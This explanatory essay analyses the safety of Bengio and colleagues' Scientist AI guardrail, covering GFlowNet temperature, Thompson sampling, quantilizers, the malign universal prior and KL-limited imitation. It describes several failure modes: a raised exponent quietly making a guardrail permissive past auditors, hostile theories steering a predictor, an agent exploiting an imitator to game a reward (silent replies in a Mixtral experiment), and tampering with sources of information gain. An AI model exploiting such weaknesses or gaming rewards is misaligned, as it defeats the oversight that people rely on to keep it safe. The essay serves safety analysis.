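For any two objects, the ratio of their probabilities is the ratio of their rewards raised to the power β. At β = 0 this ratio is always 1, so every object is equally likely, whatever its reward. As β goes to infinity, the ratio grows without limit whenever the first object has the higher reward, so all the probability moves to the object with the highest reward, or is split equally among objects that tie for it. Zhang, Dai and colleagues proved both limits for a perfectly trained GFlowNet in *Let the Flows Tell* (2023).

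The four theories show what happens in between:

| β | A | B | C | D | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 35.5% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 19.7% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 10.5% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1.0% |

At β = 4, raising the rewards of 8, 6, 4 and 2 to the power of β gives 4,096, 1,296, 256 and 16. The estimate averaged over the theories drops to 3.5%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit now allows the action it blocked before. The estimate falls below the limit when β is about 3.3.

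The exponent applies to the prior as well as the likelihood. With β = 4, each observation counts as if it had been made four times, and each extra bit in a theory's length divides its prior by 16 instead of 2. If C fits the data as well as A but is one bit longer, the sampler draws A 16 times as often as C.

Raising β above 1 can make a system overconfident. Suppose a true theory and a false one start out equally probable. The chance that the data will ever favor the false theory by 20 to 1 or more is at most 1 in 20, so odds of 20 to 1 are a fair statement of confidence. With β = 4, the same evidence produces odds of 160,000 to 1, so the system can be almost certain of a false theory far more often than those odds imply.

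### Concentration from data alone

Data can have a similar effect at β = 1. Suppose two theories start equally probable, and each observation is 1.05 times as likely under the first as under the second. The likelihoods of independent observations multiply, so the odds favoring the first theory are only 1.05 to 1 after one observation but 1.05^200, or about 17,000 to 1, after 200. In the four-theory example, if each observation favored A and B over C and D by 1.05 to 1, the estimated chance of harm would fall below 5% after 38 observations.

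This is how Bayesian learning works, and it is harmless if the leading theory is right. If A is true, the chance of harm really is 1%, and the guardrail should allow the action. In their 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues treat the relative probabilities of theories as a measure of how much uncertainty the data leave about which one is correct. That uncertainty should shrink as evidence accumulates.

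Raising β can also remove uncertainty that more data would not. Suppose A and C are the only theories, and they make the same predictions about everything the system can observe. A then stays twice as probable as C however much data the system gets, and the estimated chance of harm stays at 17.3%. Raising β to 4 cuts that estimate to 3.9% with no new evidence. Theories that differ only about unprecedented disasters may well make the same predictions about everything the system can observe, because the data contain no such disasters.

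Concentration is dangerous when every theory under consideration is wrong. Suppose a safety valve fails in 3% of uses, but the system considers only two theories, a failure rate of 1% and a failure rate of 10%. If they start out equally probable, the average is 5.5%. After 1,000 uses and 30 failures, the data favor the 1% theory by

0.1^30 × 1.1^970

or about 14 billion to 1. The system is now almost certain of a failure rate that is a third of the true one. A guardrail with a 2% limit would have blocked the use of the valve at first and would now allow it. More data would only make the system more certain, and random sampling would not help because it would almost never draw the other theory.

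Adding a theory with a 3% failure rate would solve the problem in this example. Bengio and colleagues accordingly put no limit on the length of a theory and rely on the prior to give long theories less weight. They leave open which language the theories should use and whether the Bayesian approach depends too much on that choice.

The system can also favor another theory when the correct one is among its candidates. For large molecules, Bengio and colleagues expect it to trust approximations from chemistry over the equations of quantum physics, because it could not compute what the exact equations predict. They note that such approximations might be valid only in specific domains. Data from inside a domain could make the system very confident in an approximation that fails outside it, where a guardrail may have to judge actions.

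Repetition can produce false confidence too. If 200 web pages report the same measurement and the system treats them as independent, it raises the likelihood of that measurement to the power of 200. A likelihood ratio of 1.05 to 1 then becomes about 17,000 to 1. To avoid this, the system would need a theory in which the pages copied one another.

### Why researchers raise the exponent

People who use GFlowNets to search for good objects have a strong reason to raise β, because poor objects usually far outnumber good ones. Suppose there are a million molecules with a score of 4 for every one with a score of 8. A sampler would find an 8 about once in 500,000 draws at β = 1, and about once in 1,000 at β = 10.

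In the first GFlowNet paper, Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues described the exponent β as a way to control how selective the generator is. They confirmed that training on R^4 instead of R shifted the sampled molecules toward higher scores, and they list β = 10 in the settings for the molecule experiment. With a sharpened reward, the GFlowNet was a better optimizer than PPO, the reward-maximizing method. After a million samples, its best 1,000 molecules averaged 8.17, compared with 7.82 for PPO.

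In an ordinary GFlowNet, changing β requires retraining the network. In *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets*, Kim, Ko, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2023) made β an input, so one network can sample at whatever β the user requests. A small added network converts β into a number that divides the scores of the possible next steps. The smaller this number is, the more often the sampler picks the highest-scoring step.

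Researchers trained a network to design short DNA and RNA sequences that bind to a target, sampling each sequence with probability proportional to its reward raised to the power β. They trained it at values of β between 10 and 50, then measured its loss at β = 5,000, where a sequence with a 1% higher reward should be about 4 × 10^21 times as likely. The loss stayed stable, while ordinary GFlowNets trained directly for β = 5,000 were extremely unstable. In another test, the network learned from a fixed dataset, and when β was set above the training range, it produced samples that scored higher than the dataset.

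Instability at high β had made it hard in practice to turn a sampler into a maximizer. Kim and colleagues' design largely removes that instability for short sequences and small molecules, but they have not fully explored much larger or more complex objects. They value variety partly because estimated rewards are often wrong, and a very high β gives up much of the protection that variety provides against those errors.

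### Samplers that solve optimization problems

Zhang and colleagues used GFlowNets directly as optimizers. One task was to take a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs, and find the largest group of points in which no two are joined. They set the log reward to β times the size of the group, tried values of β from 1 to 5,000, and settled on 500.

At β = 500, one extra point multiplies a set's probability by e^500, or about 10^217. A graph with 300 points has only about 10^90 subsets, so an exact sampler would practically always return a set of the largest possible size. The trained GFlowNet did not, even though the researchers kept the best of 20 samples for each graph. Its sets were on average 4.6% smaller than a specialist solver's on graphs with 200 to 300 points, and 13.1% smaller on graphs with 800 to 1,200 points. A PPO-based method, which was trained to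 maximize, fell short by 5.4% and 25.1%, so the GFlowNet came closer to the maximum. On the smaller graphs, the GFlowNet's remaining shortfall must come from imperfect training rather than from the target distribution.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Ant Colony Sampling with GFlowNets for Combinatorial Optimization*, applied a similar method to route planning, again with Yoshua Bengio as a co-author. One task was the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The reward was e^(−β × length), and β rose from 200 to 1,000 during training. For 500 random cities in a square with sides of length 1, the shortest trip averages 16.55. At β = 1,000, a trip is about 22,000 times as likely as one that is 0.01 longer.

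After further rounds of search starting from the GFlowNet's proposals, the trips were 1.56% longer than the shortest possible for 500 cities and 2.63% longer for 1,000. When a reward-maximizing network supplied the proposals, the trips were 1.77% and 2.87% longer. Much of the improvement came from the search, which included small local changes to each trip. Without these changes at test time, the GFlowNet's trips through 500 cities averaged 21.72 in length, and the maximizer's were shorter, at 18.83.

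Raising β made the network's trips shorter and more alike, but at β = 2,000 they became longer as well as less varied, probably because the network explored too little during training. Starting with a low β and raising it gradually, as Kim and colleagues did, encourages exploration early on.

These values of β are large partly because of the units of length. If the same cities lay in a square with sides of length 100, a β of 10 would have the same effect as 1,000 does here. For theories, β can't be rescaled this way, because the reward is a prior times a likelihood and only a β of 1 gives the posterior.

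### What would keep β at 1

The 2025 design could use a higher β when searching at run time for short explanations that make a particular answer more certain. In discussing these searches, Bengio and colleagues cite the route-planning work for the point that changing the temperature can turn GFlowNets into approximate combinatorial optimizers. They also suggest using such searches to defend the guardrail against attacks.

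This could be compatible with accurate probabilities if β affects only which explanations the system finds, not how much weight each one gets. Suppose someone samples the four theories at β = 4 and then weights each draw by R^(1−β), which here is 1/R³. With enough draws, the weighted average returns to 19.7%. But D comes up only about once in 354 draws, so a small sample would probably miss it.

The training objective does not keep β at 1 by itself. Like the correct objective, one based on the fourth power of the reward has a single solution. A network that reached it would have zero loss but would estimate the chance of harm at 3.5%. More computing power would bring the network closer to this wrong answer. Someone has to choose the right target and check that later versions of the system still use it.

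Estimating 3.5% instead of 19.7% is a failure of epistemic caution by the standard that Bengio and colleagues set in the 2026 design. This failure is hard to notice in a working system because nobody can compute the exact posterior for realistic questions.

Developers could detect errors in forecasts of common events by comparing them with outcomes. If the system gave a 3.5% chance of harm in each of 1,000 similar cases and harm followed in about 200, they would know something was wrong. No such record exists for unprecedented disasters, so developers would have to assume that a system with the right β for common events also has the right β for rare ones.

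Developers may also be tempted to raise β. A guardrail that blocks too many harmless actions burdens its users, and a higher β would make it more permissive without changing its 5% limit. Auditors reading the guardrail's rules would immediately see a new limit, but could easily overlook a new exponent inside the sampler. Training the Predictor without a temperature input would remove the simplest way to raise β, though developers could still retrain it toward a sharper target.

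## What Thompson sampling shows about optimizing by posterior sampling

Raising β turns a sampler into a maximizer by sharpening its distribution. Thompson sampling, a method for making repeated decisions, ends up maximizing reward with β fixed at 1. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for allocating medical treatments. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes it as widely used, in applications including recommendation and finding shortest paths. It draws each theory with exactly its posterior probability, yet loses hardly any reward in the long run. This makes it a good test of whether a system that draws from a posterior is a weak optimizer.

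### Two levers

Suppose a slot machine has two levers, and each pays $1 with a fixed chance that the player doesn't know. The left lever pays 40% of the time and the right one 60%. Statisticians call this a two-armed bandit. A theory of the machine is a pair of numbers, one for each lever's chance of paying. Before the first pull, the player considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for both. Thompson sampling then repeats four steps:

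1. Draw a theory from the posterior. Say it puts the left lever's chance at 0.35 and the right lever's at 0.71.
2. Take the action that would be best if that theory were true, which here means pulling the right lever.
3. Observe the result. Say the lever pays.
4. Update the posterior. The average estimate for the right lever rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

The player pulls each lever with exactly the posterior probability that it is the better one. As results come in, that probability concentrates:

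| Left lever's record | Right lever's record | Chance that the next pull is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| No pulls | No pulls | 50% |
| No pulls | 1 win in 1 pull | 67% |
| 4 wins in 10 | 6 wins in 10 | 80% |
| 40 wins in 100 | 60 wins in 100 | 99.8% |

The randomness helps the player earn more. A player who instead always pulls the lever with the higher average estimate may give up on the right lever too early. If the right lever fails on its first pull, its estimate drops to 1/3. The left lever's true chance is 40%, so its estimate may stay above 1/3 forever, in which case the player would never try the right lever again. Under Thompson sampling, there is still some probability that the right lever pays off often, so a later draw will bring the player back to it.

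### How little reward it loses

The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward a player loses by not pulling the best lever every time. Over T pulls it equals

R(T) = Σ (μ* − μₐ) × E[Nₐ(T)]

where μ* is the best lever's chance of paying, μₐ is lever a's chance, and E[Nₐ(T)] is the expected number of pulls of lever a. In the example, each pull of the left lever costs 20 cents on average. A player who chose levers by coin flip would lose $100 over 1,000 pulls and $100,000 over a million.

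Lai and Robbins proved a lower limit on regret for any method whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every machine of this type, which excludes always pulling the same lever. In the long run, such a method must pull a worse lever at least about ln T / K(μₐ, μ*) times, where K is the KL divergence between the two levers' payoffs. For chances of 40% and 60%, K is about 0.081. That gives roughly 85 pulls of the left lever in the first thousand and 170 in the first million, or losses of $17 and $34. These figures are rough because the limit describes growth over very long runs.

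Thompson sampling reaches this limit. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, first proved that its regret grows only logarithmically, though with larger constants than the limit allows. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, closed the gap by proving that, for any ε > 0,

R(T) ≤ (1 + ε) × Σ (μ* − μₐ) × (ln T + ln ln T) / K(μₐ, μ*) + C

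where the sum covers the worse levers and C depends on ε and the machine but not on T. Their proof requires levers that either pay a fixed amount or nothing, with chances that never change, and a player who starts with the uniform prior. In *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), Agrawal and Goyal also matched the limit. They added a bound of order √(NT ln T) for N levers, which holds however close together the levers' payoffs are.

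### From levers to whole environments

Most decisions, unlike pulling a slot machine's lever, affect what a system can do next. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning handles this by drawing a complete model of the environment from its posterior at the start of each episode. The agent computes the best policy for that model, follows it until the episode ends, and updates the posterior.

Osband, Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved that the regret of posterior sampling over T steps grows at most in proportion to τS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where τ is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. A hundred times as many steps therefore raises the bound only tenfold, so the bound on average regret per step falls. The result is an average over environments drawn from the prior, so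 it gives only a weak guarantee for an environment to which the prior assigns very low probability.

*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) tightened the bound by a factor of √S, which is 10 for an environment with 100 states. It also conjectured that posterior sampling achieves the best possible rate. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proved this for the leading term, if the agent draws from the exact posterior. The proof allows any prior, including one in which all the unknown rewards and transitions depend on one another.

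*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives the most general result. It covers environments that can depend on the entire past, hide part of their state and allow irreversible mistakes. The agent needs a countable list of possible environments that includes the true one. It draws an environment, follows the best policy for it for long enough to cover nearly all the future reward it cares about, and then draws again. Over time, the expected gap between the agent's future reward and what the best policy would earn from the same position shrinks to zero, though the theorem doesn't give a rate.

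Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why this works by sorting the environments the agent might draw into three kinds. The first kind has a best policy that is also nearly best in the true environment, so drawing one does no harm. The second kind predicts more reward than the true environment can give, and the agent discovers this by acting on the prediction. The third kind predicts too little reward, and the agent considers these environments less likely after it draws one of the first kind and earns more than they predicted.

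The guarantee is limited because it compares policies only from the agent's current position. Once the agent falls into a trap where every action is equally bad, any action counts as optimal. To show that total regret also grows more slowly than time, Leike and colleagues had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes and that its planning horizon doesn't grow too fast.

Leike and colleagues also warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case one contains treasure. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a theorem along these lines for two other definitions of asymptotic optimality. Such an agent eventually causes every conceivable event, including its own destruction, unless it becomes unable to cause that event. Thompson sampling doesn't meet the stricter definition, and Leike and colleagues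 left open whether it meets the other.

Another of their examples shows that acting on one randomly drawn theory can be more reckless than averaging over all of them. Suppose there are 101 levers. The first always pays 99 cents. One of the other 100 always pays $1 and the rest pay nothing, but the player doesn't know which one pays. A player who averages over the theories pulls the first lever every time and, over 100 pulls, earns $1 less than the best lever would have paid. Thompson sampling never pulls the first lever, because under every theory some other lever is better. It tries about 50 levers before it finds the right one, and so earns about $50 less than the best lever would have paid. If the empty levers caused harm, each pull of one would be an accident that averaging would have avoided.

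### Language models that sample hypotheses

Nobody can compute an exact posterior for open-ended tasks, but approximate versions of posterior sampling can still work. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, divided the procedure among three language models, using GPT-4o for most experiments. One model proposes a hypothesis about the environment, and another acts for an episode as though the hypothesis were true. The third then revises a written summary of what has been learned and what remains uncertain.

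According to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), this agent kept the original algorithm's efficient exploration, including in the word-guessing game Wordle. The regret theorems don't cover it, since its "posterior" is text without exact probabilities. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a similar principle to robots. It draws one of several written instructions, which each make the robot behave differently. Another model then uses the results to refine the choice of instructions.

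### What does the optimizing

Besides the posterior draw, Thompson sampling relies on a payoff defined on the world, a step that picks the best action, and feedback from the results. Removing each one from the two-lever example shows what it contributes.

Without feedback, the player keeps drawing from the starting distribution, pulls each lever half the time and loses $100 in every 1,000 pulls. The loss is the same if the player learns the levers' chances almost perfectly but skips the best-action step and flips a coin to choose between them.

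The posterior doesn't make either lever better until someone specifies what counts as a good result. Suppose someone starts paying the player $1 whenever a lever fails. The same record of wins and failures gives the same posterior, but the player now settles on the left lever.

The draw is easier to replace. Two other methods, KL-UCB and Bayes-UCB, pull the lever with the highest plausible chance of paying, without drawing theories. Both also match the Lai and Robbins limit, though Thompson sampling did better in simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues.

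Random draws therefore don't keep optimization mild by themselves. Thompson sampling draws theories in proportion to their posterior probability at every step, yet in the long run it almost never pulls the worse lever. It is mild only early on, while the posterior is still broad. These results don't count against quantilizers, because a quantilizer draws from a fixed base distribution.

### Which parts Scientist AI has

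The Predictor in the 2026 design is meant to have none of these three features. Its training objective doesn't favor any event in the world over another, it returns probabilities instead of choosing actions, and the consequences of its answers can appear only in the data for a later training run.

That last provision leaves some feedback between one training run and the next. But a bandit player uses such feedback to choose the next pull, whereas a retrained Predictor only becomes better informed. A Predictor has no payoff, so regret isn't defined for it, and the theorems about Thompson sampling give no reason to think a Predictor built as intended would steer the world. Whether training could give it a hidden goal anyway is a separate question.

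Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that code outside the Predictor can supply the missing parts. To run Thompson sampling on the slot machine, a short program would only have to query the Predictor for the probability of each theory, draw one theory according to those probabilities, pull the lever that is best under that theory, and include the result in the next query.

The research cycle in the 2025 design comes closer to Thompson sampling. The system forms theories from data and proposes experiments to distinguish them, people carry out or simulate the experiments, and the results feed back into the data. The payoff is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which theory is right. A separate generator samples experiments, favoring the more informative ones, instead of always choosing the best one.

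A system that seeks knowledge has no direct reason to want money or power, but its experiments aren't necessarily safe. Leike and colleagues contrast Thompson sampling with BayesExp, an agent that spends whole phases maximizing expected information gain. Thompson sampling takes only actions that are best under some plausible theory, while BayesExp explores the possible environments completely. An agent seeking information could have reason to enter a trap just to learn what is inside, even if no theory recommends doing so.

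Bengio and colleagues would use the Scientist AI itself as a guardrail to keep the generator from proposing dangerous or unethical experiments. They also worry that the system might tamper with the sources of its information gain, much as an agent might tamper with its reward. To prevent this, they would exclude tampering from the permitted experiments and treat the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which it plans experiments. But the exclusion could have loopholes, because someone has to specify in advance what counts as tampering.

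## Whether a prior over theories is a safe distribution to sample from

Unlike Thompson sampling, a quantilizer draws its actions from a fixed distribution that people already trust, which limits how much harm it can do. For posterior sampling to be mild optimization in the same sense, the prior would have to be the trusted distribution.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in *Quantilizers* (2016) while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and samples one in proportion to its base probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise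 between a human and a maximizer. An AI that maximized its stock market profits would ignore the risk of causing a crash, while a quantilizer based on ordinary traders' behavior would rarely choose a strategy that almost no trader uses.

The guarantee follows from one inequality. Keeping only a fraction q of the probability means dividing what remains by q, so that it adds up to one again. If γ(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by the action's cost c(a), which must not be negative, and adding up over all actions gives

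Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. With q = 0.01, a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance under the quantilizer. The designers don't need to know what the disaster would be, because the proof works for any cost.

According to *explained simply quantilizers*, no method can achieve more utility within the same worst-case limit if the designers know only that the base distribution has a bounded expected cost. A rule that multiplied an action's probability by more than 1/q would exceed the limit if all the cost fell on that action.

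The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If 1% of the base's choices were disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause a disaster every time. Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster takes three bad choices in a row, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance under the base. The chance of disaster under the base is then one in a billion. The same quantilizer can raise the chance of each bad choice to one in ten, which raises the chance of disaster to one in a thousand, a million times the original risk.

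People have some grounds for trusting a base distribution of human actions, because they have seen what usually follows from such actions, but they have no comparable record for a prior over theories.

### How far the posterior can move from the prior

Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the factor by which the data change a theory's probability:

P(H | D) / P(H) = P(D | H) / P(D)

The right side is the theory's likelihood divided by the evidence, P(D), which is the average likelihood of all the theories, weighted by the prior. The corresponding ratio for a quantilizer never exceeds 1/q, but a posterior has no fixed limit. A single theory's ratio can't exceed one divided by its prior, but longer theories have ever smaller priors. Under Bengio's suggested prior, a theory 100 bits long has a prior probability of about 10^−30. If the data rule out every other theory, its probability rises by a factor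 of about 10^30, which a quantilizer could match only with a q of about 10^−30.

The ratio also tends to grow with the data. If a theory gives each observation twice the probability that its rivals do, 100 observations cancel a 100-bit disadvantage in the prior. The prior therefore does not give posterior sampling a bound like the quantilizer's.

A bound on the ratio of posterior to prior would prevent the system from learning that an initially improbable theory is true. If the posterior could be at most 100 times the prior, a true theory with a prior of one in a million could never rise above one in ten thousand, however strong the evidence.

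The prior does place a weaker limit on how much the data can raise a theory's probability. Averaged over all the datasets possible under the prior, weighted by their probability, a theory's posterior equals its prior. The data therefore have at most a 1% chance of multiplying the probability of any given group of theories by 100 or more. But that 1% is calculated from the prior, so the limit gives little assurance to someone who doubts the prior or already has a dataset that favors the wrong group.

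### What makes a theory dangerous

The quantilizer's proof assumes that every action has a cost. A theory has no cost of its own, because it does harm only through the predictions it leads to. For example, an accurate theory of how a swindler works helps a guardrail stop swindles. The dangerous theories are those that wrongly predict that a harmful action is safe.

Which theories are dangerous to sample depends on which theory is true. In the four-theory example, if D is true, then A and B are dangerous because they imply a 1% chance of harm when the real chance is 90%. If A is true, D is only overcautious. Calculating the expected loss from sampling the prior therefore requires knowing how likely each theory is to be true, which the prior was supposed to supply.

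Averaging also limits the effect of a falsely reassuring theory. The nonsensical fifth theory, which predicted no harm, got the action past the guardrail's 5% limit because it held 80% of the posterior. Any share below about 75% would have been too small. A smaller share is enough when the other theories' estimates are closer to the limit. If they put the chance of harm at 6%, for example, the fifth theory needs a share of only 17%.

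A falsely reassuring theory therefore usually needs a large share of the posterior to get a dangerous action approved. To get that share, it must be short and fit the existing data well, yet still be wrong about the action. Most wrong theories would meet these conditions only by accident, but a more troubling possibility is a theory designed to meet them.

### Theories with agendas of their own

Theorists call Bengio's suggested prior the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior, when it covers every possible computer program. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in the 1960s. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the prior's most influential programs might contain intelligent beings who try to manipulate whoever relies on it.

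Mark Xu lays out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A very short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few rules. If such a universe runs for long enough, beings with preferences may evolve in it and gradually gain control of it. To count as a theory, the program also needs a rule for turning the simulation into predictions. Xu suggests, for example, reading one cell at regular intervals. Beings who worked out this rule could make the cell reproduce the data that people elsewhere were feeding to their predictor. Once the predictor gave the program enough weight, the beings could change a prediction that mattered.

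They would have to decide whom to target. *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes a scenario in which they simulate a random sample of civilizations, find the data to which those civilizations apply the prior, and concentrate on the predictions that would be most valuable to corrupt.

Whether such programs would dominate depends on their length. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose an honest theory of a camera's images takes 400 bits, some for the laws of physics and the rest for the camera's location. A simulated universe and its output rule might take 300 bits. If its inhabitants divided their influence equally among 2^60 possible targets, that would be equivalent to adding 60 bits to the program, for a total of 360. The hostile program would then be 2^40, or about a trillion, times as probable as the honest theory. With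 2^120 targets, the total would be 420 bits, and the honest theory would be about a million times as probable as the hostile program.

The result also depends on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the choice of language (strictly, of universal computer) as a long-standing open question. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, which becomes unimportant as data accumulate. But a constant of 100 bits can change the odds between two theories by a factor of 10^30, enough to reverse either result in the camera example.

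Critics doubt that the beings could carry out their plan. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no program can compute the universal prior exactly, so the beings could neither use it nor simulate anyone using it, though they might still make useful guesses about people who used an approximation. They would also have to find out which part of their universe the program reads. If they had to guess among a billion equally likely cells, they would lose another 30 bits.

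### Ten extra bits and a neutral prior

In their 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues respond to Christiano's worry by arguing that a hidden agenda would lower both a theory's prior and its likelihood. The agenda would take extra bits to describe, and just ten bits of "agentic instructions" would cut the prior by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. An elaborate agenda would take many more bits. It would also tend to make the theory's predictions worse, and any computing used for planning a takeover would be unavailable for explaining the data. They still call for more research on the threat.

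The first penalty works against an honest theory with an agenda added. If the modified theory makes the same predictions as the original until some future moment, data from before then cannot change the ratio of their probabilities. The modified theory keeps 1/1,025 of their combined probability. If it predicted no harm, it would lower the estimated probability of harm from 19.7% to 19.68%.

However, the figure of 1,024 applies to a single modification, and ten bits can encode up to 1,024 different modifications. The combined weight of the hostile modifications depends on what fraction of the total they make up, which Bengio and colleagues do not estimate.

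The penalty doesn't apply to Xu's programs. In the Game of Life, for example, the beings emerge from the rules without anyone adding agentic instructions, so the relevant comparison is between the whole program and the whole honest theory.

Limited computing power is a better defense against these programs. A real system could not simulate a universe for billions of years to obtain a prediction, and the 2025 design disadvantages theories whose predictions take a lot of computing. But this defense would weaken with more computing power, whereas Bengio and colleagues expect the design to become safer. Building a fixed penalty for computing time into the prior would avoid this conflict, but it could also penalize true theories that take a lot of computing to use.

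In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues base their safety argument on the neutrality of the prior. They want it to be broad, for example favoring short causal models without ruling any out. They assume that mechanisms that could support a difficult harmful plan take up only a small part of the space of models. A posterior can also include a model of a malicious agent without being such an agent. If that model came to dominate the posterior, people could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. The Guardrail would also become more cautious, because a good model of a malicious agent predicts the harm the agent will do.

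This reply works for villains inside the world the system is predicting. For example, a theory that a chatbot is secretly manipulating its users predicts harm to those users. But Xu's beings are outside that world and choose what their theory predicts, so it would predict a low chance of harm whenever that suited them, and the Guardrail would not become more cautious. Asking for explanations might still expose the theory if the Explainer proposed a statement such as "these data come from a simulation" and the Predictor gave it a high probability.

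Consequence invariance doesn't rule out hostile theories, because the exact posterior has that property whatever prior it starts from. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting neutrality is only as good as the "evenness of the prior". Their safety theorem covers a Predictor that gives a hostile explanation more weight than the posterior does, but not a posterior that already gives it too much weight.

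### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

A theory that behaves normally until something new happens can also cause trouble while its probability is small, if an optimizer exploits it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues studied agents that maximize a reward but must stay close to a model of trusted people. Companies usually fine-tune language models this way, measuring closeness by KL divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) had already explained the link between this method and Bayesian posteriors.

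Cohen and colleagues describe quantilization as closely related to a KL limit, but a KL limit is looser. A quantilizer that keeps one part in 22,026 of its base distribution has a KL divergence of 10 nats, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most 2.2%. An agent with a KL limit of 10 nats can raise it to about 76%, because the limit applies to an average over actions and not to each action separately.

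Imitation causes a further problem because an imitator that has seen limited data might give, say, a 1% chance to an action that the trusted person would never take. An agent that copies this imitator perfectly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

The main theorem shows how an agent can exploit such leftover probabilities. The imitator, ξ, is a Bayesian mixture of all computable models of the trusted people, with shorter models weighted more heavily. Let U be the agent's utility function, E an event that has never happened before, and v any level of expected utility below the maximum. When E occurs, there is a policy that achieves more than v and whose KL divergence from the imitator is at most a constant times

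d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history))

K is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognizes something, and d is a small constant. The last term measures the complexity of the product of v and the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. If the utility function, the event and this product are all simple, a small KL budget is enough for nearly optimal behavior. The bound doesn't depend on how safely the trusted people behaved.

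To prove it, Cohen and colleagues pair each model of the people with a modified model that makes identical predictions until E occurs and then switches to the nearly optimal policy. The switch adds Δ bits to the program, so the modified model's prior is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Since E has never happened, both models fit the data equally well, and no amount of training changes this ratio. At least a fraction 2^−Δ of the mixture therefore predicts that the people will switch. An agent can follow only that fraction and stay within Δ bits of KL divergence from the mixture.

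Measured this way, the 1,024-fold penalty in the 2025 design is ten bits, or 6.9 nats. It keeps a hostile theory's influence on an average very small, but an agent with a budget of 10 nats could overcome it.

More training data hardly helps. Simple unprecedented events become rarer over time, but only slowly. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

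They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation and earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. Mixtral wrote the student's side and was also the agent's base model. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, which the reward model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Mixtral gave empty messages a low probability at first, so the agent used much of its budget on the first few. Once the pattern was established, Mixtral gave further empty messages a high probability, so they used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rated the original Mixtral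 teacher above the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates. When the conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, empty messages were about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

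The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple behavior that people rarely show, at a small KL penalty. It doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies are generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. Mixtral is also only roughly comparable to an ideal Bayesian imitator.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a Predictor that only reports probabilities, because such a Predictor doesn't maximize a reward. It would apply if someone used the Predictor's forecasts of how trusted people would behave as the base for a reward-seeking agent.

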